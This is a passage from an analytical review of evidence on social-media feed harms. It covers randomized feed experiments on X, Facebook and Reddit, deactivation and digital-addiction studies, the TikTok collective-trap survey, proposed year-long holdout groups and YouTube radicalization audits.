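| Farquhar and co-authors | Reward gained by changing preferences | Choices if earlier posts had no effect on preferences | The causes of preference change |
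| Chee and colleagues | Choosing an item labelled harmful | None, though other feeds serve for comparison | Labels, choices on and off the platform, and changes in taste |
| Carroll and co-authors (2024) | Influence the person would not want | Depends on the definition | The person's standards over time |

The feed comparison is the only test that doesn't require a model of the user, and it can't show whether a difference is harmful. Chee and colleagues come closest to a hazard analysis because they start with a list of things to avoid, but they leave others to write the list. The remaining tests require an estimate of what people's preferences would have been under other circumstances, which nobody can observe directly.

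### Testing the methods on real people

None of the simulations described here involved people responding to a live feed. Krueger and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Evans, and Carroll and colleagues invented their users, while Chee and colleagues took users' tastes from real ratings but assumed how those tastes would change. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

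A company could test part of the method with a trial. It would train the model on existing logs, predict how people's choices would change under a new feed and under a random one, and then give each feed to a small group. If the predictions were wrong, the company would have no reason to trust the model's estimates of preference shifts either. The group given the random feed could become unrepresentative, because many people might get bored and leave.

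Accurate predictions would be encouraging but would not prove that the model had correctly identified users' preferences. If it correctly predicted that a teenager would watch twice as many dieting videos by June, the company would still have to ask her or check on her health to find out whether she enjoyed them or found them distressing.

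## Experiments that change what the feed shows

Several research teams have randomly assigned real people to see different feeds. Because the groups differ only by chance at the start, any later difference between them probably comes from the feed. Almost all of these trials concern politics, so they offer little evidence about dieting videos, but they test whether a feed can change what its users think about public issues and about one another.

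These experiments most often measure affective polarization, which means dislike of political opponents. Researchers ask Democrats and Republicans how warmly they feel towards supporters of each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Some report only the rating of the other party, while others report the gap between the two ratings. The choice matters because the gap can also shrink when people cool towards their own side.

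### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. Andrew Guess and co-authors published the results in *Science* in 2023. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that these users saw a substantially different mix of political content and engaged less with the platforms, but that the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. In related trials, researchers limited reshared posts, moved like-minded sources down the feed or removed political adverts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that these trials didn't change polarization either.

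Taken at face value, the trials found neither an accident nor a state of the feed that leads to one, but other researchers have questioned the trials' conditions. Gauthier and colleagues mention concerns about studies that academics run in partnership with a platform, citing *Independence by permission*, a 2023 commentary in *Science*. They also warn that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing, citing, among others, a 2024 letter to *Science* by Bagchi and co-authors. If Meta's ranked feed was calmer than usual around the election, the trial that compared it with the chronological feed could have missed an effect that the everyday ranked feed has.

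Greater independence would not solve another problem, which is that the researchers turned ranking off for people who were already used to it. If turning it off does not reverse whatever effects turning it on had, a null result does not show that ranking never affected those people.

### X with ranking switched on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of switching X users from a chronological feed to a ranked one, and the reverse. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of the accounts they followed and a ranked feed, which was the default. The researchers worked without X's cooperation, with funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation. The polling firm YouGov recruited American users, who each agreed to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks between July and September. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological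 feed beforehand and 3,759 the ranked one. Roughly half of each group had to switch.

The table gives the effect of switching, in standard deviations. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the feed had no effect.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.140 (p = 0.014) | −0.055 (p = 0.081) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 (p = 0.016) | 0.035 (p = 0.150) |
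| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | 0.083 (p = 0.026) | 0.000 (p = 0.992) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.123 (p = 0.007) | 0.007 (p = 0.773) |
| All policy and news attitudes together | 0.124 (p = 0.004) | 0.017 (p = 0.453) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 (p = 0.824) | 0.002 (p = 0.883) |

These shifts are small but not negligible. People who switched to the ranked feed were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 1.8 to 13.0 points. They were also 4.7 points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). The changes came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

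If turning ranking off had an equal and opposite effect to turning it on, it should have lowered the combined attitude score by about 0.12. The estimated change was 0.017, and its p-value implies a confidence interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.06, so an equal and opposite effect is very unlikely. The test of turning ranking off had three times as many participants as the test of turning it on, so a small sample can't explain the difference.

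Gauthier and colleagues think changes in whom people follow explain the result. The ranked feed showed users posts from accounts they hadn't chosen, including conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. Those who later return to the chronological feed still see the activists' posts because they now follow them. At the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed chronological. This comparison used only the few hundred participants who ran a browser extension.

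Another explanation is that the two groups differed to begin with. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often had a degree and more often used X for hard news. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but users who want control over their feed may also differ in ways no survey recorded.

The account-following explanation would also fit the results from 2020. After years of ranking, a Facebook user's list of pages and groups may partly reflect what the algorithm once suggested, and a chronological feed draws on that list. If this explanation is right, switching off a harmful ranking rule would remove the hazard for new users, but existing users may still follow many of the accounts the rule led them to.

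### Is a changed opinion a loss?

Some participants ended the summer more conservative than they would otherwise have been. Calling that an accident requires identifying who lost what, and the survey answers don't show this. A participant might care more about inflation because she saw misleading posts, or because she learned what groceries cost people poorer than herself. If the feed had moved opinion equally far in the liberal direction, many of the people alarmed by the result would presumably have welcomed it, and many others would have been alarmed instead. They would be judging the opinion itself, which belongs in political argument rather than hazard analysis.

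The trial by Stray and colleagues did test factual beliefs, by asking participants to tell real headlines from altered ones. None of the five alternative feeds had a detectable effect on their scores. Most of the questions about Trump and Ukraine asked for judgements instead. An analyst could still look for harm by checking whether false claims caused people's new opinions, but would have to trace particular opinions to particular posts.

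The more serious worry is about society. Citizens may have an interest in elections that no single company can tilt in either direction. If stakeholders list the loss of such elections as an accident, a feed that favours one side by more than an agreed margin becomes a plausible hazard. On X in 2023, conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected and 14.6% of the chronological ones. The company's owner need not have intended this, since an earlier study that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when it launched in 2016, under different owners.

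But the finding of a conservative tilt depends on using the chronological feed as the baseline. Liberal posts made up 33.0% of the same ranked feeds, nearly twice the conservative share, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. Compared with an equal split between the two sides, the ranked feed leaned liberal, though slightly less than the chronological feed did. A regulator would have to choose a baseline before anyone could say whether X had broken a rule against political favouritism.

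### Moving hostile posts up or down

Neither switch changed how people felt about their opponents. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; revised version in *Science*, 2025) reports a different result on the same platform, from an experiment that targeted hostile posts directly. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X completed a ten-day trial. The researchers needed no permission from X because they worked through a browser extension. It intercepted each participant's ranked feed and sent it to their server, which returned the posts in a new order.

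A large language model scored every political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and about one post in ten met that standard before the researchers intervened. After three days with an unaltered feed, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants. In a parallel experiment, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics. Each experiment had a control group whose feed had no such changes.

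A day after the trial, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did (−4.79 to −0.17). The effects were slightly larger in short surveys inside the feed, which also measured mood. On a 100-point scale, anger fell by about 5 points with fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 with more, and sadness moved in the same directions. These mood changes were no longer detectable in the survey after the trial. Three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

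This result is the closest these trials come to evidence for a hazard. A company can measure and limit the share of hostile posts, and changing that share changed how people felt. The evidence that this leads to a loss is much weaker. Feeling two degrees colder towards opponents injures nobody, and Stray and colleagues acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether affective polarization undermines democratic norms or leads to violence. Stakeholders could avoid having to prove those later effects by counting mutual hostility as a loss in itself, though some coldness may be deserved, for instance towards people who really do want to jail their opponents. Brief anger is closer to dissatisfaction than to a loss, unless it recurs every day for years.

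Designers also can't use these results to decide where to set the limit. The first experiment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the second raised it by only 23%, yet the effects were about the same size. The inserted posts may have had an unusually strong effect because they matched the reader's views. The intervals are also wide enough that the true effects could differ several-fold. Setting a safety constraint such as "hostile posts must stay below 5% of the feed" would require a curve relating exposure to effect, and two uncertain estimates are not enough to draw it.

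Piccardi and colleagues compare their result to about three years of the long-run rise in American polarization. This conveys the size of the effect but can mislead, because the national trend has lasted for decades and nobody knows whether a change after one week of treatment would last until the next month. It is also uncertain whether less hostile feeds reduce engagement. The 2024 version reports no statistically significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, but The Decoder, a technology news site, says of the published study that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes.

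### Five alternative feeds for six months

Stray and colleagues applied the browser-extension method to Facebook, Reddit and X at once for six months around the 2024 US election. They tested five ranking methods, three chosen through a competition among researchers and two of their own. Two of the five used language-model classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit to find posts with constructive qualities such as compassion or reasoning. The final sample contained 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the ordinary feeds.

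Their polarization index combines the thermometer gap with a question about how comfortable people are having friends in each party. The next table gives the effects on that index, on an index of users' experiences, and on time spent on X. Effects on the two indexes are in standard deviations, and the intervals are calculated from the reported standard errors.

| What the feed did | Polarization (95% interval) | User experience | Minutes a day on X |
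|---|---|---|---|
| Moved constructive posts up | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) | −0.016 | +0.48 |
| Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) | −0.064 | +0.36 |
| Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) | −0.010 | −0.51 |
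| Added posts from reliable news outlets | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) | −0.068 | +0.19 |
| All five together | −0.027 (−0.051 to −0.003) | −0.038 | +0.32 |

It is encouraging that all five feeds moved polarization in the intended direction, but the effect is tiny and the evidence for it is weaker than the headline result suggests. Stray and colleagues report that the gap between the two thermometer ratings narrowed by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40. Taken alone, that change is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, with a confidence interval from about −3.0 to 0.1. They had also registered ten main outcomes in advance, and with that many tests there is a fair chance that one will pass at the 5% level by luck. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.005, which the polarization index, at about 0.02, would not meet.

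The decline in user experience would pass. People in the altered feeds reported slightly fewer good experiences or more bad ones, such as seeing something that affected them negatively. The effect was strongest for the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. News can be upsetting, and people may have wanted to read some of the replaced posts. For these two feeds, a small reduction in hostility came with a small increase in dissatisfaction. A company that tuned its feed using only user surveys might well reject the version with added news, even though it had the largest effect on polarization.

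It is also unclear how much of the narrower gap is an improvement. The estimates suggest that people warmed towards the other party and cooled towards their own by about the same amount, though neither change is significant by itself. A feed that made everyone equally cold towards both parties would get the best possible score on the index. The trial found no detectable effect on support for political violence, empathy for the other side or well-being, but it found a small rise in general trust in other people.

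The altered feeds lowered active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit and raised it by 0.32 on X. These results bear on the common assumption that a less hostile feed must cost the platform money. The averages are almost identical to those for the two feeds that use Google Jigsaw's classifiers, and on X the five separate estimates average only 0.13, so the combined figures may reflect those two feeds much more than the other three. The feed meant to interest both parties reduced time on X by half a minute. Jigsaw helped to fund the trial, especially the two feeds that use its classifiers, and several of its staff are co-authors. The other funders were mostly foundations and non-profits, and the work is still a preprint.

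For hazard analysis, the trial is best understood as a test of a proposed control. It shows that outsiders can change feed content on three platforms for months without driving users away. It doesn't establish that the ordinary feeds were dangerous, because everything the researchers measured is several steps removed from the loss the control is meant to prevent.

### Compared with which feed?

The two trials on X compared its ranked feed with different alternatives, which may explain why only one found an effect on how much people dislike their opponents. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect in 2023 when they compared the ranked feed with a chronological one, which can also be full of hostile posts if the user follows hostile people. In their data, ranking raised the share of political posts only from 46.5% to 50.2%, so the two feeds may have been too similar on this point to affect people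 differently. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect in 2024 when they compared the ranked feed with a version of it that hid most of the hostility. The studies also had different users and took place a year apart.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) made a third comparison in an audit of Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They asked users about the posts that different ranking methods would select. Compared with a chronological feed, Twitter's engagement ranking amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents. Users also did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm picked for them. This is good evidence that users were dissatisfied and that the ranking exposed them to more posts that might do harm. Because the study did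 not change anyone's feed, it doesn't show that any effect on users' attitudes lasted beyond the survey.

Milli and colleagues then ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see (their stated preferences). This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may also have shown people more posts that agreed with their existing views. The engagement feed therefore looks worse than the stated-preference feed if the harm is exposure to hostility, but possibly better if the harm is less exposure to opposing views.

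| Baseline | How the ranked feed on Twitter or X compares |
|---|---|
| Chronological feed | More hostile posts (Milli and colleagues); more conservative opinions but no detectable change in hostility towards opponents (Gauthier and colleagues) |
| Ranked feed with hostile posts moved down | Feelings towards the other party about 2 degrees colder (Piccardi and colleagues) |
| Feed ranked by stated preferences | More angry and partisan posts, perhaps fewer that agree with the user (Milli and colleagues) |
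| Equal shares of liberal and conservative posts | Nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones (Gauthier and colleagues) |

All of these comparisons are legitimate. The chronological baseline suits a legislator who is considering whether to give users a right to turn ranking off. The less hostile ranked feed is a better standard for a company's own engineers, because it shows what they could achieve by changing a few weights. For questions about hostility, a company that wanted to look safe would choose the chronological baseline, and a critic would choose the less hostile ranked feed, so analysts should name the baseline before they see the results.

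### What a few weeks can miss

The shortest of these studies tested whether filter bubbles, in which recommendations show people only views like their own, polarize attitudes. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They built a site that they describe as mimicking YouTube's interface and gave some participants more partisan recommendations than others. They detected no polarizing effect on attitudes. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average before answering a survey, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

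That is useful evidence against the more dramatic fear that an evening of partisan videos turns a moderate into an extremist. It can't settle what happens to someone who watches for an hour every day for three years, so the "short-term" in the paper's title is appropriate.

A rough calculation shows that a short trial could detect little even if feeds did great damage. Stray and colleagues put the rise in American affective polarization at about 0.6 degrees a year over the last four decades. Suppose, implausibly, that feeds now cause the entire rise, and that changing someone's feed stops any further increase without undoing the past. The people with the new feed would then differ from the others by 0.08 degrees after seven weeks and 0.3 degrees after six months. The uncertainty in the six-month trial was about 1.5 degrees in either direction, so researchers using the same design would need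 about a quarter of a million participants to detect the six-month difference.

The calculation depends on effects building up and lasting. If a feed's influence instead faded within days, removing the feed would quickly reveal its full effect, and a null result after seven weeks would be much more reassuring. It is largely unknown which pattern holds. An outside researcher told Simon Makin, writing for *Scientific American*, that the effects of reranking X might dissipate or compound over time. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers on the 2023 trial works, suggests that party identity may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. Stray and colleagues argue that users adjust to a new algorithm within about three months, so six months should capture the lasting effect. That may be true of how people use an app, but it is less obviously true of their hostility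 toward others.

Longer trials would still miss effects that reach everyone at once. Suppose that ranking rewards angry posts, politicians respond by writing angrier ones, and the whole country becomes five degrees colder towards its opponents as a result. Suppose also that a user's own ranked feed adds one more degree. A trial that moves half of its participants to a calmer feed will find an effect of one degree, because both halves are still exposed to the angrier politicians. Stray and colleagues make the plausible but untested prediction that a similar effect would add to the benefit of their feeds. If a platform adopted one of them for everybody, creators would have a reason to write more constructive posts, and the benefit might exceed what the trial measured.

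Trials also measure average effects among people who volunteer. Only 3.7% of those who completed the screening survey for the six-month trial joined the sample, and they had to be willing to let strangers read and rearrange their feeds. The extension changed what they saw only on a computer, where they spent less than ten minutes a day on the three platforms combined. Their phones still showed the ordinary feeds. A trial of this size could not be expected to include the one reader in 50,000 whom a stream of incitement moves to violence.

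A platform could better estimate the society-wide effect by changing its feed for whole regions at different times, which would give local politicians and news outlets a reason to adapt. Outside researchers couldn't run such a trial through a browser extension. They would need the company's cooperation, which would raise the same doubts about independence that followed the 2020 study.

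## Experiments in which people quit or limit their use

The trials described so far left people in the app and changed what it showed them. Economists have instead paid people to stop using the app, and asked them how they feel and how much money they would want for stopping. The answers often conflict. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow randomly assigned 580 people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks and compared them with 1,081 who kept it. According to *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), a paper on tools for limiting Facebook use, the people who left spent more time with family and friends, watched more television, used other social media less and reported greater well-being. They also used Facebook much less after the experiment ended. Yet the median user in the same experiment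 valued Facebook at $100.

Facebook was good for these people if judged by the price they put on it, but it slightly worsened their mood. They may have had trouble controlling their use, or dreaded being the only one of their friends to leave. Both measures may also have been accurate, because people can value hearing from a cousin abroad even if it doesn't make them happier.

### Six weeks away before an election

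*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial from the 2020 US presidential campaign. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), and paid more than a quarter of them to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The control groups also deactivated, but only for the first of those weeks. The trial therefore measures the effect of five additional weeks away, and it would understate the benefit of quitting if the first week had a lasting benefit for the control groups.

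Allcott and colleagues found that quitting Facebook improved people's scores on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and quitting Instagram improved them by 0.041. If emotional state follows a bell curve, the Facebook effect would move a person from the middle of the population to just above the 52nd percentile. PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You Happier* (2025) puts the two effects at about 15–22% of what psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy typically achieve. The effects can seem small because they are far below those of therapy, or large because quitting an app is free.

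Reason magazine concluded that the study found little evidence that social media hurts its users. That is a fair description of the average user, but the effects may vary widely between people. In an exploratory analysis, people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect. The Instagram result fits the common worry about young women, but it could be a chance result of comparing several subgroups and would need to be confirmed in another trial. The benefit of leaving Facebook may also have been unusually large because the study took place in the weeks before a bitter election. Eight of the 27 co-authors worked for Meta, which raises the same question about independence as in the other 2020 trials.

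### Project Mercury and the problem of expectations

Meta also ran a quitting study in 2020 with the survey firm Nielsen, code-named Project Mercury. The study became public through a lawsuit by US school districts against Meta and other social media companies. According to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the court filing, Meta cancelled further work and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings.

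Meta disputes this account. Its spokesman Andy Stone implied that the study was flawed and that the company was disappointed because the study failed to overcome "expectation effects", Fast Company reports. Someone who has read for years that Facebook makes people miserable may feel better after quitting because she expects to, or may only say that she does. Drug trials deal with this by giving the control group a placebo, but participants in a quitting study know whether they have quit. At least one employee was unconvinced and wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", according to Firstpost.

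Stone's objection is reasonable, but it applies to every experiment in which people knowingly quit, including the election study that Meta's researchers co-wrote. Expectations could also make quitting feel worse for people who dread missing their friends. Researchers could partly check for this by asking participants beforehand what they expect, then seeing whether only those who expected to feel better improve. They could also measure something that expectations are less likely to affect, such as hours of sleep recorded by a watch. Mercury is weak evidence either way, since the public knows it mostly through quotations chosen by lawyers who are suing the company. The decision not to publish it is a separate problem, because if companies publish only the studies they like, their products will look safer than they are.

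### How much use do people regret?

Another way to tell harm from preference is to let people limit their own use. Kleinberg and colleagues' model, described earlier, assumes that a user's impulses conflict with her considered wishes. In *Digital Addiction* (*American Economic Review*, 2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated how much social media use such conflicts cause. They ran a randomised experiment with two main treatments.

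In one experiment, researchers paid people to use social media less for a limited time. Use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that social media is habit-forming. In the other, they let people set limits on their own future screen time, and use fell substantially. People who always stopped when they meant to wouldn't need such a limit, so the drop suggests that many participants had a self-control problem.

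That fall may understate how much self-control problems increase use, because people who underestimate how tempted they will be may set their limits too loosely or not set any. An evening of unplanned scrolling also strengthens the habit that leads to the next one. Allcott and colleagues found that participants were partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid too little attention to how habits form. They included both facts in an economic model and estimated that people would use social media 31% less if they had no self-control problems. For someone who spends two hours a day on these apps, that would be about 37 minutes less.

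In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) round this to "about one-third" and recommend that policymakers consider measures that help users act on their long-run preferences. The brief draws on the same experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation. "Addiction" here means a combination of habit and lack of self-control, and a person can have some of both without qualifying for a diagnosis.

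The estimate is one of the better attempts to measure use that people don't want, but unwanted use isn't necessarily harmful. The 37 minutes might displace sleep or a dull television programme. There is some evidence that they displace sleep. According to *Hooked on your smartphone?*, from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Gentzkow works, participants said they were less likely to lose sleep or to use their phones to procrastinate or escape anxiety. The other 69% could also be harmful. The girl in the dieting example, who by December wanted the videos, would have set no limit, so this method would have classified her viewing as a preference.

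### A price for quitting alone and a price for everyone

Even people with perfect self-control can be stuck on an app they wish did not exist. Suppose everyone in a class would be happier if nobody used TikTok, but anyone who leaves alone misses the jokes and the invitations. Each student stays, so an observer who looks only at individual choices wrongly concludes that they all like it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) call this a product market trap and tried to measure it among American college students in the summer of 2023.

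They first asked 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. To discourage students from overstating this amount, they had a computer draw the offer. A student who would accept less than the offer would receive the full offer for quitting, and a student who wanted more would keep the account and receive nothing. Overstating the amount couldn't raise a student's payment and might lose her a deal she would have liked.

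The researchers then described a larger study, which would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up. In one version, they would also ask the other participants to quit in exchange for money. In the other version, one randomly chosen student would decide whether all participants, including herself, had to quit. The others would get just enough money to compensate them for quitting, so she wouldn't need to worry about making them worse off. If she secretly went back to the app, the deactivation would end for everyone.

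| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users wanted for quitting alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment they wanted if the others were also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who preferred that everyone quit | 60% | 46% |
| Average amount non-users would pay for everyone to quit | $65 | $39 |

The first and third rows together give the dollar value of being left out. If a campus without TikTok is valued at $0, using TikTok while everyone else does is worth −$24 to the average user, because she would pay $24 for a campus without it. She would need to be paid $55 to quit alone, so being the only one without TikTok is worth −$24 − $55 = −$79. She stays because losing $24 is better than losing $79. For Instagram, the same calculation gives −$6 for staying and −$53 for leaving alone.

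The second row suggests that the trap would be hard to escape. Even with their classmates asked to quit, users still wanted $39 on average to give up TikTok. A student whose classmates had all left would therefore be tempted to go back, so a mutual promise to quit might not last. Bursztyn and colleagues compare this to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off.

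The researchers put the same questions to 272 users of map apps such as Google Maps to test whether students' answers simply reflected a dislike of technology companies or of watching other people stare at their phones. The map users also valued the product less when the question was about everyone, which suggests that such dislikes play some part. But the value stayed well above zero, and the drop was significantly smaller than for Instagram. Among users who said they would prefer a world without the platform, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, given by 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok. A third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction, so some of what looks like a social trap may be a self-control problem that people hope a general ban would solve.

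The result is more convincing for TikTok than for Instagram, where fewer than half of users wanted everyone to quit and the median user would have needed about $10 to agree to it. The Instagram figure for non-users comes from only 25 people. The order in the table also reversed when users were asked, with no money at stake, whether they would rather live in a world without the platform. Only 33% of TikTok users said yes, compared with 57% of Instagram users. A four-week break may appeal to people who don't want TikTok gone for good, but this wouldn't explain why more Instagram users favored a world without the platform than a four-week break.

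Selection is another weakness. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram. The large study also never took place, because the researchers didn't recruit enough students at any university. They acknowledge that their instructions came close to deception. Students in the Instagram survey thought, on average, that the study had a 45% chance of going ahead, so they may have considered their answers less carefully than if they had been certain it would.

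This loss matters for a list of accidents because it falls on a group and none of the usual records reveal it. The company sees a student who opens the app every day and would refuse $40 to stop. It doesn't see the non-user, who may be losing the most. Whether TikTok harms the average user again depends on the baseline. She is better off with it than if she quit alone, but worse off than if her campus didn't have it.

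However, people wouldn't call every trap a harm. In a separate survey of 500 Americans, Bursztyn and colleagues found that 91% of iPhone owners would prefer Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year, but hardly anyone would call the annual release an accident. Missing out on friendships at 19 seems more serious than carrying last year's phone, but that is a judgement about which interests matter, and we can't derive it from the dollar figures.

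### What disappears along with the feed

None of these experiments tests a recommender on its own. Someone who deactivates Facebook loses the ranked feed, but also her friends' posts, her messages, her groups, the news and the adverts. She gains free time, and in these studies she gets paid. Suppose that losing touch with friends lowers her mood by 0.10 standard deviations, getting away from the ranking raises it by 0.10, and extra sleep raises it by 0.06. The researchers would record an improvement of 0.06, the same as if only the sleep had affected her mood. The ranking could therefore be much more harmful than the total suggests, or harmless.

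The same difficulty applies to the trap. Even if TikTok had a chronological feed, a student might still have to be on it to keep up with her friends. But a product's design can make things worse for people who don't use it. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's messaging app, which makes Android owners stand out by showing their messages in green bubbles. A ranking formula could have a similar effect if it concentrated everyone's attention on the same few videos each day.

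*'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* points out that people more often want to limit some of their use than to quit. They may want to scroll less through the newsfeed while still posting in a university group, or to stay off Facebook during exams but not in the holidays. A study that hid only the feed would come closer both to what they want and to testing the feed. But it would still compare a ranked feed with no feed, so a designer would learn little from it about which ranking to use.

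### Holding some users back for a year

To compare rankings, researchers need people who keep their friends and messages but get a different feed for long enough that slow effects can appear. Companies already have such people, because when a platform changes its design, it often exempts some accounts, called a holdout group, and compares them with everyone else. Most of these users never learn that they are in a holdout group, so this method also avoids much of the problem with participants' expectations that Meta raised about Mercury.

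Moehring and colleagues, the working group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, want to make long holdout experiments compulsory. Most company experiments last days or weeks, and a change that makes people more satisfied after a year may look like a failure at first because they spend less time on the app. Under the proposal, a platform would start a new holdout group every year and freeze its version of the app for at least 12 months. It would then publish how many people in each group were still active after one, six and 12 months, what they said about their experiences, and how they scored on measures of harm or benefit such as well-being. An independent auditor would check the work.

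Meta has already withheld adverts from a group of users for years, and Twitter did the same with personalised feeds. The Twitter group is closer to the comparison needed here, but the study that Moehring and colleagues cite used it to examine politics, not users' health.

The holdout group should be large enough to detect a change of one percentage point. If 20% of users say the app makes them lose sleep, the company would need survey answers from about 12,500 people in the group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 21%. That is easy for a platform with hundreds of millions of users. Rare harms require larger groups. If one user in 1,000 develops a serious problem and the new design raises that rate by a tenth, the company would need nearly 800,000 people to have the same chance of detecting the increase. The working group therefore recommends including extra minors and extra people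 from the heaviest 1% or 0.1% of users, where the harm may be more common.

A company could manipulate the comparison, for example by no longer retraining the models that serve the holdout group. That group's feed would get steadily worse, which would make the new design look better than it is. This risk is one reason for the audit. The company would also choose its own measures of harm, though the working group wants it to use, where possible, measures that outside researchers have validated.

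The proposal makes an exception for changes meant to prevent immediate harm, such as a fix that stops the feed from aggravating eating disorders. The platform may give these to both groups at once, provided they don't increase engagement or revenue. It would be hard to defend leaving the girl in the dieting example with a feed known to be dangerous just for a clean comparison. But once both groups have the fix, the holdout can't show whether it worked.

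A yearly holdout also compares only this year's app with last year's, so if the feed was already damaging people's sleep, both groups would suffer and the difference could be zero. A platform may make dozens or hundreds of changes to its algorithms in a year, and the comparison would measure only their combined effect. Moehring and colleagues see an advantage in this, because companies wouldn't have to disclose individual changes, but a ranking team that wanted to fix a problem would still have to find out which change had caused it. To learn whether ranking itself does harm, a platform would have to keep another group on a different kind of feed for just as long, as Twitter did.

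Like the trials of altered feeds, a holdout of scattered individuals would miss effects that reach everyone, including a collective trap. To detect such a trap, a platform would have to hold back whole campuses or towns. Both designs would raise a problem of consent. People in a year-long test of their mental health arguably have a right to know about it, but if the company tells them which feed they have, their expectations could again affect their answers.

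## Audits of live platforms and surveys of users

The experiments described so far changed either the feed or a person's access to it. Other researchers record what the platform does without changing it. In the dieting example, an automated account that poses as a 14-year-old girl would show only which videos the app offers. Browsing records from volunteers also show which videos people watch, while complaint buttons and surveys show which ones they object to. None of these methods collects health data that would show whether the girl becomes ill, so researchers usually have to assume that the hazard leads to the loss.

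### Did YouTube lead viewers to extremism?

Researchers' answers in a long dispute about YouTube have depended partly on which of these things they recorded. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) tested the claim that viewers progress from provocative political channels to white supremacist ones. They compared ordinary media channels with three communities: the "Intellectual Dark Web", whose members discuss controversial subjects such as race and IQ; the alt-lite, which flirts with white supremacist ideas but denies holding them; and the alt-right, which promotes ideas such as a white ethnostate.

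The researchers tracked commenters through more than 72 million comments on 349 channels. People who at first commented only in the two milder communities consistently went on to comment on alt-right channels, and they made up a significant fraction of the alt-right's commenters.

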